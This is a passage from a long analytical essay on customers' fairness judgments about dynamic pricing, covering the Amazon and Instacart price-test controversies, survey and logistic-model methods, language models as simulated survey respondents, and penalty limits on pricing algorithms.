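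Suppose a hotel has been full on 20 nights, 19 because of festivals and one because a flood closed the highway. If the pricing algorithm is given only bookings and prices, all 20 nights look alike in its data. What it learns about charging more on busy nights will come almost entirely from the festivals, and it will apply that to the next flood.

Giving a pricing algorithm the missing facts would not be enough to make its prices fair, and could make them less fair. People who urgently need a room are less likely to refuse a high price. An algorithm with data on the flood can therefore predict more accurately how much they will pay, and if it is still set to maximize revenue, it will charge them more. The landlord whose tenant had taken a job nearby likewise charged more because he knew the tenant was unlikely to move.

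A fact left out of a pricing algorithm can still affect its prices. Kallus and Zhou recall that the office supplier Staples based prices on whether competitors had stores nearby, which meant higher prices in rural areas. The Princeton Review, a test preparation company, set prices by zip code, and Asian customers faced higher prices.

Cases like these have led researchers to define fairness as a comparison between groups. Under one of Kallus and Zhou's definitions, "price parity," two groups must face the same range of prices in the same proportions. A pricing algorithm could meet this definition and still violate the norm about price increases, since a store that raises the price of a shovel to $20 for everyone after a snowstorm has price parity.

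### Customers who only hear about the price

People can also resent a price they never saw, as they did with Wendy's, and standard tests are especially bad at detecting this. Suppose a restaurant earns 100 units of revenue, 20 of them in peak hours. It raises peak prices by 10 percent and loses 4 percent of its peak sales. Peak revenue becomes

*20 × 1.10 × 0.96 = 21.12*

which is 5.6 percent more than before. Total revenue rises to 101.12. If news of the increase then reduces visits at all hours by a fraction *f*, the restaurant breaks even when

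*101.12 × (1 − f) = 100*

so *f* is about 1.1 percent. The price applies to only a fifth of the business, but the resentment can affect all of it, and losing one visit in 90 cancels the gain.

A careful owner might first test the higher peak price by showing it to a random half of her customers and the usual price to the rest. The table gives the revenue from each group if everyone who hears the news makes 2 percent fewer visits, with 100 as the normal revenue for a group that size.

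| Who hears about the increase | Revenue at usual prices | Revenue with higher peak prices | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100.00 | 101.12 | 1.12% gain |
| Only the group paying more | 100.00 | 99.10 | 0.90% loss |
| Both groups | 98.00 | 99.10 | 1.12% gain |

When both groups hear the news, the measured gain is the same as when nobody does, even though the owner earns less from both groups than she did before the test. The measured gain would still be 1.12 percent if half the customers in each group left.

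Statisticians call this interference, meaning that what happens to one group affects the other. In pricing, they have mostly studied a different form of it. *Price Experimentation and Interference* (2023) describes platforms that raise the prices of some products and not others. Buyers switch to the cheaper ones, so the comparison group gains sales that the other group loses, and the price increase looks more harmful than it is. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) examined a test at Airbnb that raised guests' fees on some listings, and found that interference accounted for at least 32.6 percent of the estimated effect. Resentment makes a price increase look less harmful than it is, because the comparison group loses customers too.

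Better designs exist, but news can distort their results too. A company can assign whole clusters, such as cities, to one price or the other, which works if the news stays local. It can also switch everyone back and forth between two prices, but a customer angry about Monday's price may stay away on Tuesday, when the price is back to normal.

Without a comparison group, the owner has to compare visits before and after the increase. If visits normally vary by about 5 percent from week to week, and the weeks are independent, she would need roughly 165 weeks of data, or more than three years, on each side of the increase to distinguish a 1.1 percent fall from chance.

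Tmall couldn't run an ordinary price test because, according to Liu and colleagues, it is illegal to show different customers different prices at the same time. Instead, they compared the program's products with similar ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says they matched the products on brand, category and sales pattern. If customers had become annoyed with Tmall as a whole, sales of both sets of products would have fallen, and the comparison would not have shown the effect.

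### Amazon's DVDs, 2000

A price test can also become news. Between August 31 and September 5, 2000, Amazon varied the prices of 68 DVDs to see how sales and revenue would respond, according to CNNfn's *Amazon pricing flap* (2000). Customers received different discounts, from 20 to 40 percent. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, admitted in CBS News' *Sorry We Did It, Glad We Were Caught* that the company hadn't planned to tell them.

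Customers discovered that Amazon was charging different prices for the same DVD by comparing notes on DVDTalk, an online forum. One man had bought the film *Titus* for $24.49 and saw a week later that it cost $26.24. He deleted the cookies that identified him to Amazon as a regular customer, and the price fell to $22.74, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon Pays a Price for Marketing Test*. The differences were larger on more expensive items. A *Planet of the Apes* set cost $64.99 in one web browser and $74.99 in another a few seconds later, Computerworld reported.

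Forum members concluded that Amazon was charging loyal customers more. A spokeswoman confirmed the test but wouldn't say how Amazon decided who paid more. Amazon later insisted that it had varied the discounts "on a totally random basis," without using demographic information. If so, the *Titus* buyer may have seen a lower price after deleting the files only because Amazon randomly assigned him a new one.

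Outsiders couldn't check this. Don Harter, a University of Michigan professor studying DVD prices, said he had seen Amazon's prices vary at least a month earlier, by more than $10 on one *X-Files* set. That spring, customers had also discovered that some people could buy an MP3 player listed at $233.95 for $50 less. Amazon called that a random test too and offered refunds.

Amazon stopped the DVD test and refunded 6,896 customers an average of $3.10 each, according to Amazon (2000). Bezos said even a random test was "a mistake because it created uncertainty for customers." The company said it had no plans for another test, but that if it ran one, everyone who bought a test item would pay the lowest price in the test.

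ABC News' *Amazon Error May End 'Dynamic Pricing'* (2000) reported that the refunds came to $21,377.60. Amazon had about 23 million customers, so it had overcharged roughly 0.03 percent of them, but many of the others learned about it from national news. Nobody published a figure for lost business. One customer told Computerworld he wouldn't shop at Amazon again, and another said he would continue but watch prices more closely.

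An Amazon spokesman still considered the tests useful for finding the right price. The tests may well have shown how many DVDs sold at each discount, but that was all they could measure. "They don't know the level of outrage," analyst Mike May told the Los Angeles Times.

### Instacart's groceries, 2025

Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, bought the pricing-software firm Eversight in 2022. Retailers had been able to run price tests on Instacart's platform since 2023, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Instacart ending price test program after backlash*. Instacart claimed that the software could raise a grocer's sales by 1 to 3 percent. It also assured retailers that end shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment," according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025).

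Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive think tank, worked with Consumer Reports and the nonprofit news organization More Perfect Union to check the prices shoppers saw on Instacart. In September 2025, they ran five tests with 437 volunteers. Everyone in a test put the same 18 to 20 items from the same store into an Instacart cart at the same time, then took screenshots without buying anything. The researchers could use the results from 193 people, whose carts came from two Target and three Safeway stores.

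About three quarters of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. A dozen eggs at a Safeway in Washington, D.C., had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Some items were cheaper for people who paid more overall, so basket totals differed less, by about 7 percent on average.

Groundwork Collaborative calculated that this could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. A family would lose that much only if it kept landing in a higher-priced group all year. If Instacart ran short tests and assigned people at random, as it said, the higher and lower prices would largely even out for most families.

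Some shoppers saw different "original" prices, or reference prices, beside the same sale price. At one Safeway, a bottle of ketchup was on sale to everyone for $4.99, but the crossed-out price was $5.29 for some shoppers and as much as $5.59 for others. The researchers couldn't explain why the reference prices varied.

Instacart replied that it assigned customers to test groups at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. The investigation partly supports this, because it found no statistically meaningful difference in prices by age, race, gender, income or previous use of Instacart. But the volunteers weren't representative of the US population, and a sample of 193 could miss small differences.

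The company also said that most customers saw the standard price. Consumer Reports countered, in a presentation, that 92 percent paid more than the lowest price. The 92 percent comes from one Safeway in Seattle, where 62 percent of shoppers saw the same top price for a box of crackers. If that was the standard price, both claims could be true. At a Target in Ohio, however, nearly 63 percent of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals.

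Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it had copied Target's public prices and added an amount to cover its own costs, and that it had been testing how much to add. Some shoppers probably blamed Target for prices it hadn't set, and Instacart had no reason to take that into account when evaluating the test.

The groups published their findings on December 9, and at least 12 members of Congress wrote to Instacart or the FTC over the next two weeks, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Reuters reported on December 17 that the FTC was investigating. On December 22, Instacart ended all tests of item prices, saying that they had "missed the mark for some customers," but still denied that the tests had been dynamic or surveillance pricing. Retailers can still charge different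 prices in different stores and test promotions. In January 2026, New York's attorney general asked Instacart for details of its algorithmic pricing.

### Why random assignment didn't satisfy anyone

Both companies treated randomness as their best defense. It is a good defense against one accusation, because a seller that chooses at random who pays more isn't exploiting what it knows about a customer's income or loyalty. The Dutch survey suggests people would hate that kind of exploitation.

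A random price test breaks the dual-entitlement rule by design. Two people buy the same eggs at the same moment, and the eggs cost the store the same amount. The lower price becomes the reference price for the customer who pays more, and the seller can't justify the difference by pointing to a higher cost. Researchers randomize so that only chance determines who gets which price, which leaves the seller with no other reason to give a customer who asks why she paid more.

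Amazon's promise to charge everyone the lowest test price deals with most of this objection. The seller still learns who buys at each price, and nobody pays more than anyone else. But the promise works best if customers don't know about it. Someone who expects a refund may buy at a price she would otherwise have refused, and the test will then overestimate how many people would pay that price.

### Instructions with gaps

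Neither the Tmall reward nor a price test includes resentment, and two papers explain why such omissions are so common. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a program's objective with a contract. A complete contract would specify what to do in every situation, and nobody can write one. People fail to think of some situations, find others too much work to describe, and leave out terms that no court could verify. For example, an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't include a term that the peas mustn't be rotten.

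People usually manage with incomplete contracts because courts and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. When a vase is in her path, she walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

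The innkeeper's clerk could fill the gap in his instructions in the same way when the flood closes the highway, but a pricing program has only its objective. It also lacks access to Okun's implicit contract between the inn and its guests. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which nobody can specify in advance the right response to every input. (A language model that runs a shop has at least read about price gouging, whether or not it acts on what it has read.)

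People who understand a fairness norm can still make poor pricing decisions, because understanding the norm helps only if someone thinks of applying it. People at Amazon and Instacart had access to the same courts and culture as everyone else, yet they decided to test prices without telling customers.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw a lesson from the economics of pay. A school that rewards teachers for test scores may get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can work better. A seller faces a similar problem, because today's revenue is easy to measure and customers' goodwill is not. She might therefore do better with a program that pursues revenue less aggressively, even if she can't measure the goodwill this protects.

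*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses the vase to illustrate "negative side effects". An objective that covers only one aspect of the world implicitly gives everything else no value, so a program pursuing it may do great damage elsewhere for "even a tiny advantage" in that one aspect. In the restaurant example, a program that counts only peak revenue would raise the price to gain 1.12 units, even if news of the increase cost the restaurant 10.

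### What more data would cure

Pricing algorithms suffer from both of the problems that Amodei and colleagues distinguish. A program may have the wrong objective, which causes harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data," or it may have the correct objective but pursue it badly because its data are poor.

A pricing program could learn about the prices that managers avoided if it had data on them. If a seller charged enough people $20 for a shovel after enough snowstorms, the program would learn how many still bought one. But the seller would have to charge those prices first, which may cause the outcry that the data was meant to help predict. Amodei and colleagues call the general problem "safe exploration." In their example, a robot should try new ways of mopping but shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

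More sales records wouldn't supply the missing facts about cause and need, because the records don't mention the flood. The seller needs a new kind of data, and also an objective that rewards the program for using it in the customer's favor.

When both groups hear the news, a larger test still shows a 1.12 percent gain but with a smaller margin of error, so the owner becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Assigning whole cities to different prices would help only if people in the other cities didn't hear the news.

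No amount of data would correct an objective that counts only this period's revenue. A seller could instead use each customer's total spending over several years as the objective. Data would then help, but it would arrive slowly. The catalog experiment took 28 months to measure the effect of a single mailing. A store that changes thousands of prices in that time would have trouble working out which change had driven a customer away.

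## Predicting what people will call unfair

A seller who can't wait years for sales data can ask people what they think of a price before charging it. Many who call it unfair will pay it anyway, but Coca-Cola and Wendy's might have foreseen the outcries they faced if they had run such a survey.

### Building a survey from interchangeable parts

When Kahneman and colleagues changed a single detail between two versions of a question, they could attribute the difference in answers to that detail. Comparisons between unrelated questions are harder to interpret. Respondents objected far more to a price increase for snow shovels than to one for lettuce, but the two stories differ in product, amount and weather as well as the store's costs. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius had a similar problem because their 15 examples were too few for a statistical model that could separate the effects of different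 features.

A factorial vignette survey gets around this by assembling each story from interchangeable parts. The researcher chooses several factors, writes a few versions of each, and has a computer combine them at random. A survey about price increases might use these:

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Cause | The supplier charges more; demand has risen; a competitor has closed; no reason given |
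| Size | 5, 15, 33 or 100 percent |
| Product | Bottled water, burger, hotel room, umbrella, hand sanitizer |
| Buyer's need | The buyer can easily wait or go elsewhere; the buyer can't |
| Wording | A surcharge; the end of a discount; a higher price for some and a lower price for others |

These parts combine into 480 different stories. Collecting 100 answers to each would take 48,000 answers, but the researcher needs far fewer because every answer helps her estimate the effect of every factor. If she collects 1,500, about 750 will concern a buyer who can wait and 750 a buyer who can't, with roughly the same mix of causes, sizes, products and wordings in each half. She can then estimate the effect of need to within about five percentage points. Each of the four causes has only about 375 answers, so the margin of error for comparing two of them is about seven points.

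The table includes the third wording because the two Dutch examples that mentioned both a higher and a lower price were very unpopular. They were the hotel site that charged Apple users more and the supermarket in the expensive street. Those examples also differ from the rest in other ways, so the wording may not be why they were unpopular. A factorial survey could settle whether it was.

Asking 300 people about five stories each is cheaper than asking 1,500 people about one. But people who read several stories may exaggerate the differences between them, as the Canadian researchers feared, so a careful researcher would also analyze everyone's first answer separately and check that the results are similar. Her margins of error would be somewhat wider than with 1,500 people, because five answers from one person provide less information than five answers from different people.

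### From answers to a predicted share

A logistic model turns the answers into a forecast. Write *q* for the share of people who would call a price increase unfair. The odds are *q/(1 − q)*, so if 75 percent would call it unfair, the odds are 3. The model is

*ln[q/(1 − q)] = a + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each *z* describes one feature of the story, for example 1 if the buyer can't wait and 0 if she can. Each *w* is the weight of that feature, which the researcher estimates from the answers, and *a* covers a basic story in which every *z* is 0. Simply adding up percentage points could produce impossible forecasts, such as 110 percent. The logarithm of the odds keeps the predicted share between 0 and 100 percent.

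A weight can be calculated from people's answers about the two car dealers. The dealer who ended a $200 discount is the basic story, and *z* is 1 for the dealer who charged $200 above list price. Of those who heard about the discount, 42 percent called the increase unfair, so the odds were 0.42/0.58, or 0.72. For the surcharge, 71 percent did, so the odds were 0.71/0.29, or 2.45. Dividing 2.45 by 0.72 gives an odds ratio of about 3.4. Its natural logarithm, 1.22, is the weight *w*, and the logarithm of 0.72, which is −0.32, is *a*. Adding *a* and *w* gives 0.90, which converts back to 71 percent.

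That calculation only returns a number that went into it, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction. To make a prediction, the researcher has to apply the weight to another product. Suppose the hardware store had always sold a $20 snow shovel for $15 and ended the discount after the storm. In the original case 82 percent objected, so the odds were 4.56. Dividing by 3.4 gives 1.34, which means about 57 percent would object to the end of the discount.

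This forecast is rough. With about 125 people in each group of the car survey, the true odds ratio could be from 2.0 to 5.7, which puts the forecast between 44 and 70 percent. The forecast also assumes that wording matters as much for shovels as for cars. In the wage questions, cutting pay by 10 percent instead of dropping a 10 percent bonus multiplied the odds of an "unfair" answer by about 6.3, although with such small samples the difference from 3.4 could be due to chance. In Kimes and Wirtz's study of diners, discount wording made no difference for two-for-one coupons. The model can fit such exceptions with separate weights for particular combinations of features, but estimating each additional weight requires more answers.

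To test the model, the researcher can set aside a fifth of the stories, estimate the weights from the rest, and see how well they predict the answers to the stories she set aside. She should also check that her respondents resemble the seller's customers, though income seems to matter less than one might expect. In the Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius survey, each additional €1,000 of monthly household income raised the total acceptance score by only 0.7 points on a scale from 15 to 105. Each step up in education raised it by 2.6 points.

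### Vignettes for the hot-day drink and the lunchtime burger

Coca-Cola could have put a story like this to a few hundred people before its chairman spoke to a magazine:

> A vending machine in a park has been selling cans of cola for 75 cents. On a hot afternoon, the company that runs the machine raises the price to $1.00. Is this completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair?

Other versions would change one or more parts of the story. The supplier might have raised the cost of a can by 25 cents, or the new price might be 80 cents or $1.50. The machine might sell water instead of cola, or the nearest shop might be a 20-minute walk away. In the discount wording, the can would normally cost $1.00, with 25 cents off on cool days. Half the respondents could read the chairman's explanation that the higher price is fair because people want a cold drink more in hot weather. If his explanation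 increased the share who said "unfair," the company would have known that he shouldn't give it.

The survey could also test whether people object to automated pricing itself by having a temperature sensor raise the price in half the stories and an employee raise it in the other half.

The story for Wendy's has to describe a plan, because customers reacted to a plan:

> A hamburger restaurant sells its regular burger for $6. It announces that from next month the burger will cost $7 between noon and 2 p.m. and $6 at other times. Is this completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair?

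The wording could follow the three announcements compared earlier, a surcharge and two kinds of discount. Some versions could add that the restaurant needs the extra dollar to pay more staff at noon, or that the customer has only half an hour for lunch and nowhere else to eat. Another pair of stories would say only that the restaurant is considering "dynamic pricing" in one version and "surge pricing" in the other. Randomly assigning the name would separate the effect of the name from the effect of the wider audience the plan reached in late February 2024.

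Wendy's had some evidence even without such a survey. In the Dutch results, published five years before the outcry, people strongly disliked higher prices for umbrellas in the rain and for McDonald's food at an airport. These cases are fairly close to charging more for a drink in the heat or for a burger when the customer has nowhere else to go. But neither example separates the cause of the higher price from the customer's lack of alternatives, and the Dutch may judge burger prices differently from Americans.

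A seller could ask respondents whether they would still buy the burger and whether they would visit less often at other times, but the answers to the second question would be of little use in calculating profit. In the earlier restaurant example, losing about 1 percent of all visits was enough to cancel the gain from higher peak prices, and people can't forecast their own behavior that precisely. A seller can learn from the survey that most people will disapprove of the increase, but not whether it will still be profitable.

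### Asking a language model

A fitted logistic model can instantly score any price increase whose features were in the survey, but it can't account for a feature the researcher didn't think of, such as a funeral that fills the town's hotels. A language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, can take any situation described in words as input.

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, last revised in February 2026, the economists John Horton, Apostolos Filippas and Benjamin Manning put the snow-shovel question to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They began each prompt by telling the model it was a socialist, leftist, liberal, moderate, conservative or libertarian. The store in the question raised the price from $15 to $16, $20, $40 or $100. The economists collected 100 answers for each of the 24 combinations of persona and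 price, using a setting that let answers to the same prompt vary.

Socialist and leftist personas condemned the increases, while conservative and libertarian ones mostly accepted them. Larger increases generally got worse ratings, and even a few of the conservative answers about the $100 shovel were "unfair" or "very unfair."

The economists then checked whether the result depended on the exact question by repeating the experiment in ten languages, including Greek, Korean and Arabic. They also had GPT-4 write ten new versions with a different product, place or event, such as a bakery that charges more for bread before a holiday, and ten "adversarial" versions meant to change the answers for the same combinations of price and politics. Each rerun again collected about 2,400 answers. The ratings below are for an increase from $15 to $20. They come from the paper's regressions and use a scale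 from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (completely fair).

| Persona | Original | Translated | Reworded | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Leftist | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Liberal | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Moderate | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Conservative | 3.1 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Libertarian | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

In English, the pattern held after both the rewording and the attempt to break it. It was weaker in translation, where the liberal persona was slightly more lenient than the moderate and conservative ones. Horton and colleagues suggest that "liberal" and "conservative" may mean different things outside English-speaking countries.

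The researchers did not report how newer models answered the snow-shovel question, although they ran their other experiments on several. Those experiments suggest that the answers could vary by model. In one about dividing a safety budget, presenting an option as the existing arrangement multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 2.5 with GPT-4 but only 1.4 with its successor, GPT-4o. People's attachment to a reference price is a similar preference for what already exists, so a seller would need to repeat the snow-shovel test on the model it planned to use.

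### Problems with the simulated respondents

In the original run, the personas' political labels alone accounted for 80 percent of the variation in the ratings, and the size of the price increase alone for 4 percent. A forecast for a real population therefore depends mostly on how many simulated socialists and libertarians the researcher includes. Left-leaning personas always called the $20 price unfair or very unfair. If all the others had accepted it, the researcher would need 82 percent left-leaning personas to match the Canadian figure of 82 percent, and fewer than half to match the 2020 US survey, in which fewer than half of respondents objected. A researcher who can choose the mix after seeing the survey result can match almost any result.

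GPT-4's answers also varied too little. In about half the 24 combinations, all 100 answers were identical, whereas people disagreed even about the snow shovel. Asking GPT-4 the same question 100 times measures only how consistently it answers one prompt, not how much 100 people would disagree. A seller who relied on a single persona could easily get a forecast of 0 or 100 percent for an increase that divides real customers.

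GPT-4 may have memorized the original study, which is among the best known in its field, although the reworded versions make it unlikely that it was only repeating the snow-shovel result. It could still have learned from articles about politics how socialists and libertarians supposedly talk about prices. Horton and colleagues reply that good students also memorize general principles, and that this is a problem only if they can't apply them to new cases. That's reasonable, but a principle learned from old surveys may describe customers as they were in 1985 rather than as they are now.

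It is also unclear whether GPT-4 applied the dual-entitlement rule, because the experiment varied price and politics but not whether the store's costs had risen. A persona that disliked every price increase and one that disliked only unjustified increases could have given the same answers about the shovel. The most useful test would compare the shovel with the lettuce, and then with a shovel whose wholesale price had risen by $5.

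GPT-4's reaction to the size of the increase doesn't necessarily conflict with the Canadian grocery question, in which people objected about equally to prices 5, 10 and 15 percent higher in a town without competition. The shovel prices were 7, 33, 167 and 567 percent above $15, so the two ranges barely overlap, and someone who doesn't distinguish between 5 and 15 percent may well distinguish between 33 and 567. The grocery question also concerned a lasting difference between towns, not a sudden increase. And with roughly 100 people hearing each version, the Canadian survey could have missed a difference of up to about 12 percentage points in the share who objected.

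The two results may agree. On average, GPT-4's rating fell by 0.006 points for each extra dollar. Raising the price of a $15 shovel by 15 percent instead of 5 percent adds $1.50, which would lower the rating by about 0.01 on a four-point scale, too little for a survey of ordinary size to detect. The average comes from a straight line fitted to four very different prices, so the first few dollars may have a larger effect. Asking the model the grocery question, or asking people about all four shovel prices, would allow a fairer comparison.

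All three economists have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts the code for these experiments, and Horton advises the AI company Anthropic. They acknowledge that a researcher could try many prompts and publish only the flattering results. They published their code, so others can repeat the experiments with their own prompts.

### A simple forecast to beat

The economists address the problem of choosing personas by fitting the mixture to answers people have already given, then applying it to new questions. They tested this on experiments in which people divide money. They combined personas that cared about the total payoff, about equality or about themselves, in the proportions that best matched people's decisions in six simple games. In a set of more complicated games, this mixture roughly halved the average squared error compared with using the models without personas.

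A seller could model opinions about prices by supposing there are three kinds of people: those who follow the dual-entitlement rule, those who object to every price increase, and those who accept whatever the market will bear. The lettuce case puts the share who object to every increase at 21 percent. Given that share, the shovel case implies that 61 percent follow the rule and 18 percent accept any market price.

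This mixture predicts that 82 percent of people will object to any increase that breaks the rule and 21 percent to any that obeys it. In the Kahneman and colleagues surveys, 63 percent objected to the increase for the scarce apples, 76 percent to the one by the grocery chain without competition, and 91 percent to the one for the tenant with a job nearby. Only 25 percent objected when a landlord passed on his costs to a tenant on a fixed income. The predictions are off by 4 to 19 points and require no software. A language model is worth using only if its predictions are more accurate, for example by predicting fewer objections to the apple increase and more to the landlord's.

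### How well language models predict new surveys

The largest test so far suggests that language models can predict how different messages or questions change people's answers. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) collected 70 US survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate the answers of representative Americans and compared the simulated effects with the real ones. GPT-4's forecasts were about as accurate as people's pooled guesses. They also correlated strongly with the results of studies that weren't published or posted online before its training data ended, so memorization can't fully explain their accuracy.

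*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predicted effects and the real ones, where 1 would be perfect. A high correlation means that larger predicted effects tend to go with larger real ones, but the predictions can still be far off in size. According to the economist Steve Bickley, GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. If it predicted that discount wording would reduce objections by 40 percentage points, a seller should expect a reduction nearer 20. The test also concerned differences between versions of an experiment, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 can predict what share of people will call a single price unfair.

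*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions of individual people's answers. A digital twin is a language model meant to answer as a particular person would. Each twin in the paper was given one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The researchers then ran 19 new studies, on subjects including perceptions of fairness, and asked the people and their twins the same questions.

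The twins' average answers differed from people's average answers by 0.35 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no question on which people split evenly, that is about 18 percentage points. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins are roughly as accurate as a survey of ten people. Almost any seller can ask ten customers about a price, so on this evidence a simulation is useful mainly when there are hundreds of prices to check.

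Predictions for individuals were worse. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged 0.20, and twins were no more accurate than simulations given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and political party. This matters less to a seller who charges everyone the same price and so needs to know how many customers will object rather than which ones. The researchers also found the twins "hyper-rational." If that extends to prices, a twin might treat a surcharge and the end of a discount as the same thing, though much of the public doesn't.

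Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, also find that language models predict the direction of an effect better than its size, in their case for a well-known survey experiment on how accurate people think information is. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, correctly predicted the outcomes of 78 percent of 276 experiments conducted in everyday settings. But their predictions were much less reliable for experiments involving social norms and ethical dilemmas, so predictions about fair-price norms may be unreliable too.

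Accuracy also differs between demographic groups. Bickley reports that GPT-4's forecasts in the Ashokkumar study were somewhat better for white and Republican respondents. GPT-4 was also poor at predicting how an effect would differ by gender or ethnicity, according to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025). *LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias* (2025) found that the accuracy of simulated survey answers varied between groups, and that a conventional statistical model trained on real answers did slightly better overall. An average accuracy figure may therefore not hold for a seller whose customers are mostly older women, who were among the least accepting in the Dutch survey.

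There is much less evidence about other countries. The 70 experiments and the digital twins all involved Americans. The economists who gave GPT-4 the snow-shovel question in Korean had no Korean respondents to compare it with, so their results don't show how Koreans would answer. In the pandemic survey by Snir and colleagues, most Israelis objected even to a higher price for mustard. It would be useful to know whether a model that had not been trained on that survey could have predicted this result.

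### Combining people and models

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained language models further on 2.9 million human answers from 210 experiments. After this, their best model's predictions matched the spread of people's answers 36 percent better in studies left out of the training. A seller could train a model the same way on the results of a vignette survey.

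Another approach is to run the model on every question and have people answer some of them. Suppose the model labels 48 percent of the survey's 480 stories unfair. People then judge 60 stories chosen at random and call 66 percent of them unfair, while the model labels 54 percent of the same 60 unfair. The model's figure is 12 points too low on this sample, so adding 12 points to its figure for the full set gives a corrected estimate of 60 percent. A poor model doesn't bias this estimate, because people's answers correct it, but it saves the researcher little money.

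Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when combining human and simulated answers improves precision, and provide software for dividing a budget between the two. They consider simulated answers too unreliable to replace people's. The correction fixes the average for all 480 stories, but the model's predictions may still be 30 points too lenient about hotel rooms in a flood and too harsh about umbrellas. A seller who worries most about a few kinds of price increase should collect extra human answers about those.

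### Complaints and cancelled purchases

Once a price is public, the seller can record complaints, refund requests and cancelled bookings, and estimate a second logistic model in which *q* is the share of customers who complain. Unlike survey respondents, these customers have seen a real price and spent time objecting to it.

A lack of complaints is hard to interpret, however, because customers can switch to another seller without complaining. Suppose the innkeeper's clerk charges 40 families $300 a room during the flood, all of them resent it, and each has a 1 in 50 chance of complaining. The chance that nobody complains is about 45 percent. The program would then record a very profitable night with no objections, which would favor charging the same price in the next flood.

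Cancelled purchases include some of the customers who leave without complaining, but they don't show why those customers left. A traveler who closes the page on seeing a $140 room may think the price is unfair or may have only $120 to spend. The seller can learn more by comparing two price increases of the same size, only one of which customers know was caused by higher costs. If 8 percent of customers cancel after that increase and 13 percent cancel after the other, resentment could explain the difference of 5 percentage points, provided the two groups are otherwise alike.

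A program that learns only from complaints will not anticipate a seller's first violation of a norm. A seller who has always followed the norm has received no complaints about breaking it, so the program will treat an untried increase as harmless. After that increase, a small inn may receive too few complaints to learn from, while a national chain may receive thousands on the same day that newspapers learn of the increase.

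A seller can learn from other companies' first violations, though only from those that made the news. Complaints from its own customers can also improve the next survey, because customers often explain what they are comparing a price with. If several guests mention what the inn across the road charged that night, the researcher can add a competitor's price to her vignettes and measure how much it affects respondents' judgments of fairness.

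## Turning a predicted judgment into a limit on the algorithm

A forecast that 82 percent of people will call a price unfair has no effect on a pricing algorithm until the owner decides how the algorithm should use it. She can add a penalty term or a hard limit based on the forecast. Unlike the innkeeper, though, she doesn't know exactly which prices are off limits, because she has only an estimate of how many people will object.

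### Two storms

Suppose the hardware store's program evaluates raising the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $20 after a storm. It predicts that 82 percent of people will call this unfair, and the owner has set a penalty of $400 times that share, or $328. The store has 50 shovels, which will all sell at either price, so the increase would bring in an extra $250. That is less than the penalty, so the price stays at $15. If the store has 100 shovels to sell in a bigger storm, the increase would bring in an extra $500. The penalty is still $328, so the program charges $20.

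The program switches to the higher price at 66 shovels. The penalty therefore keeps the store from raising the price after an ordinary snowfall but not in the biggest storm, when the most people need a shovel and reporters are most likely to be looking for gouging.

Part of the problem is that the owner set the penalty as a fixed total instead of an amount per shovel. She may have arrived at $400 by assuming that 50 buyers would each cost her $8 in later business if they resented the price. With 100 buyers, she should have doubled it. A per-shovel penalty would be $8 times 82 percent, or $6.56, which exceeds the extra $5 however many she sells. But at a price of $25, each shovel brings in an extra $10, while the penalty can't exceed $8 even if everyone objects. The program would therefore rule out $20 but allow $25, if the shovels still sold at that price.

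She could close this gap by making the penalty grow with the gain. Write *g* for the extra revenue, *q* for the predicted share who object and *k* for a number she chooses. If the penalty is *kqg*, the increase goes ahead only if

*g > kqg*, which means *q < 1/k*

The revenue cancels out, so the penalty acts as a hard limit. If *k* is 2, the program blocks every increase that at least half of people would call unfair.

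A limit of 50 percent predicted disapproval keeps the price at $15 in both storms. It also blocks increases that customers would forgive. The 82 percent figure comes from Canadians in the mid-1980s, and fewer than half of Americans objected to the same increase in 2020. A US store that relied on the older figure might give up $500 to avoid an objection most of its customers don't have. Even customers who object may come back, as the vending machine customers gradually did.

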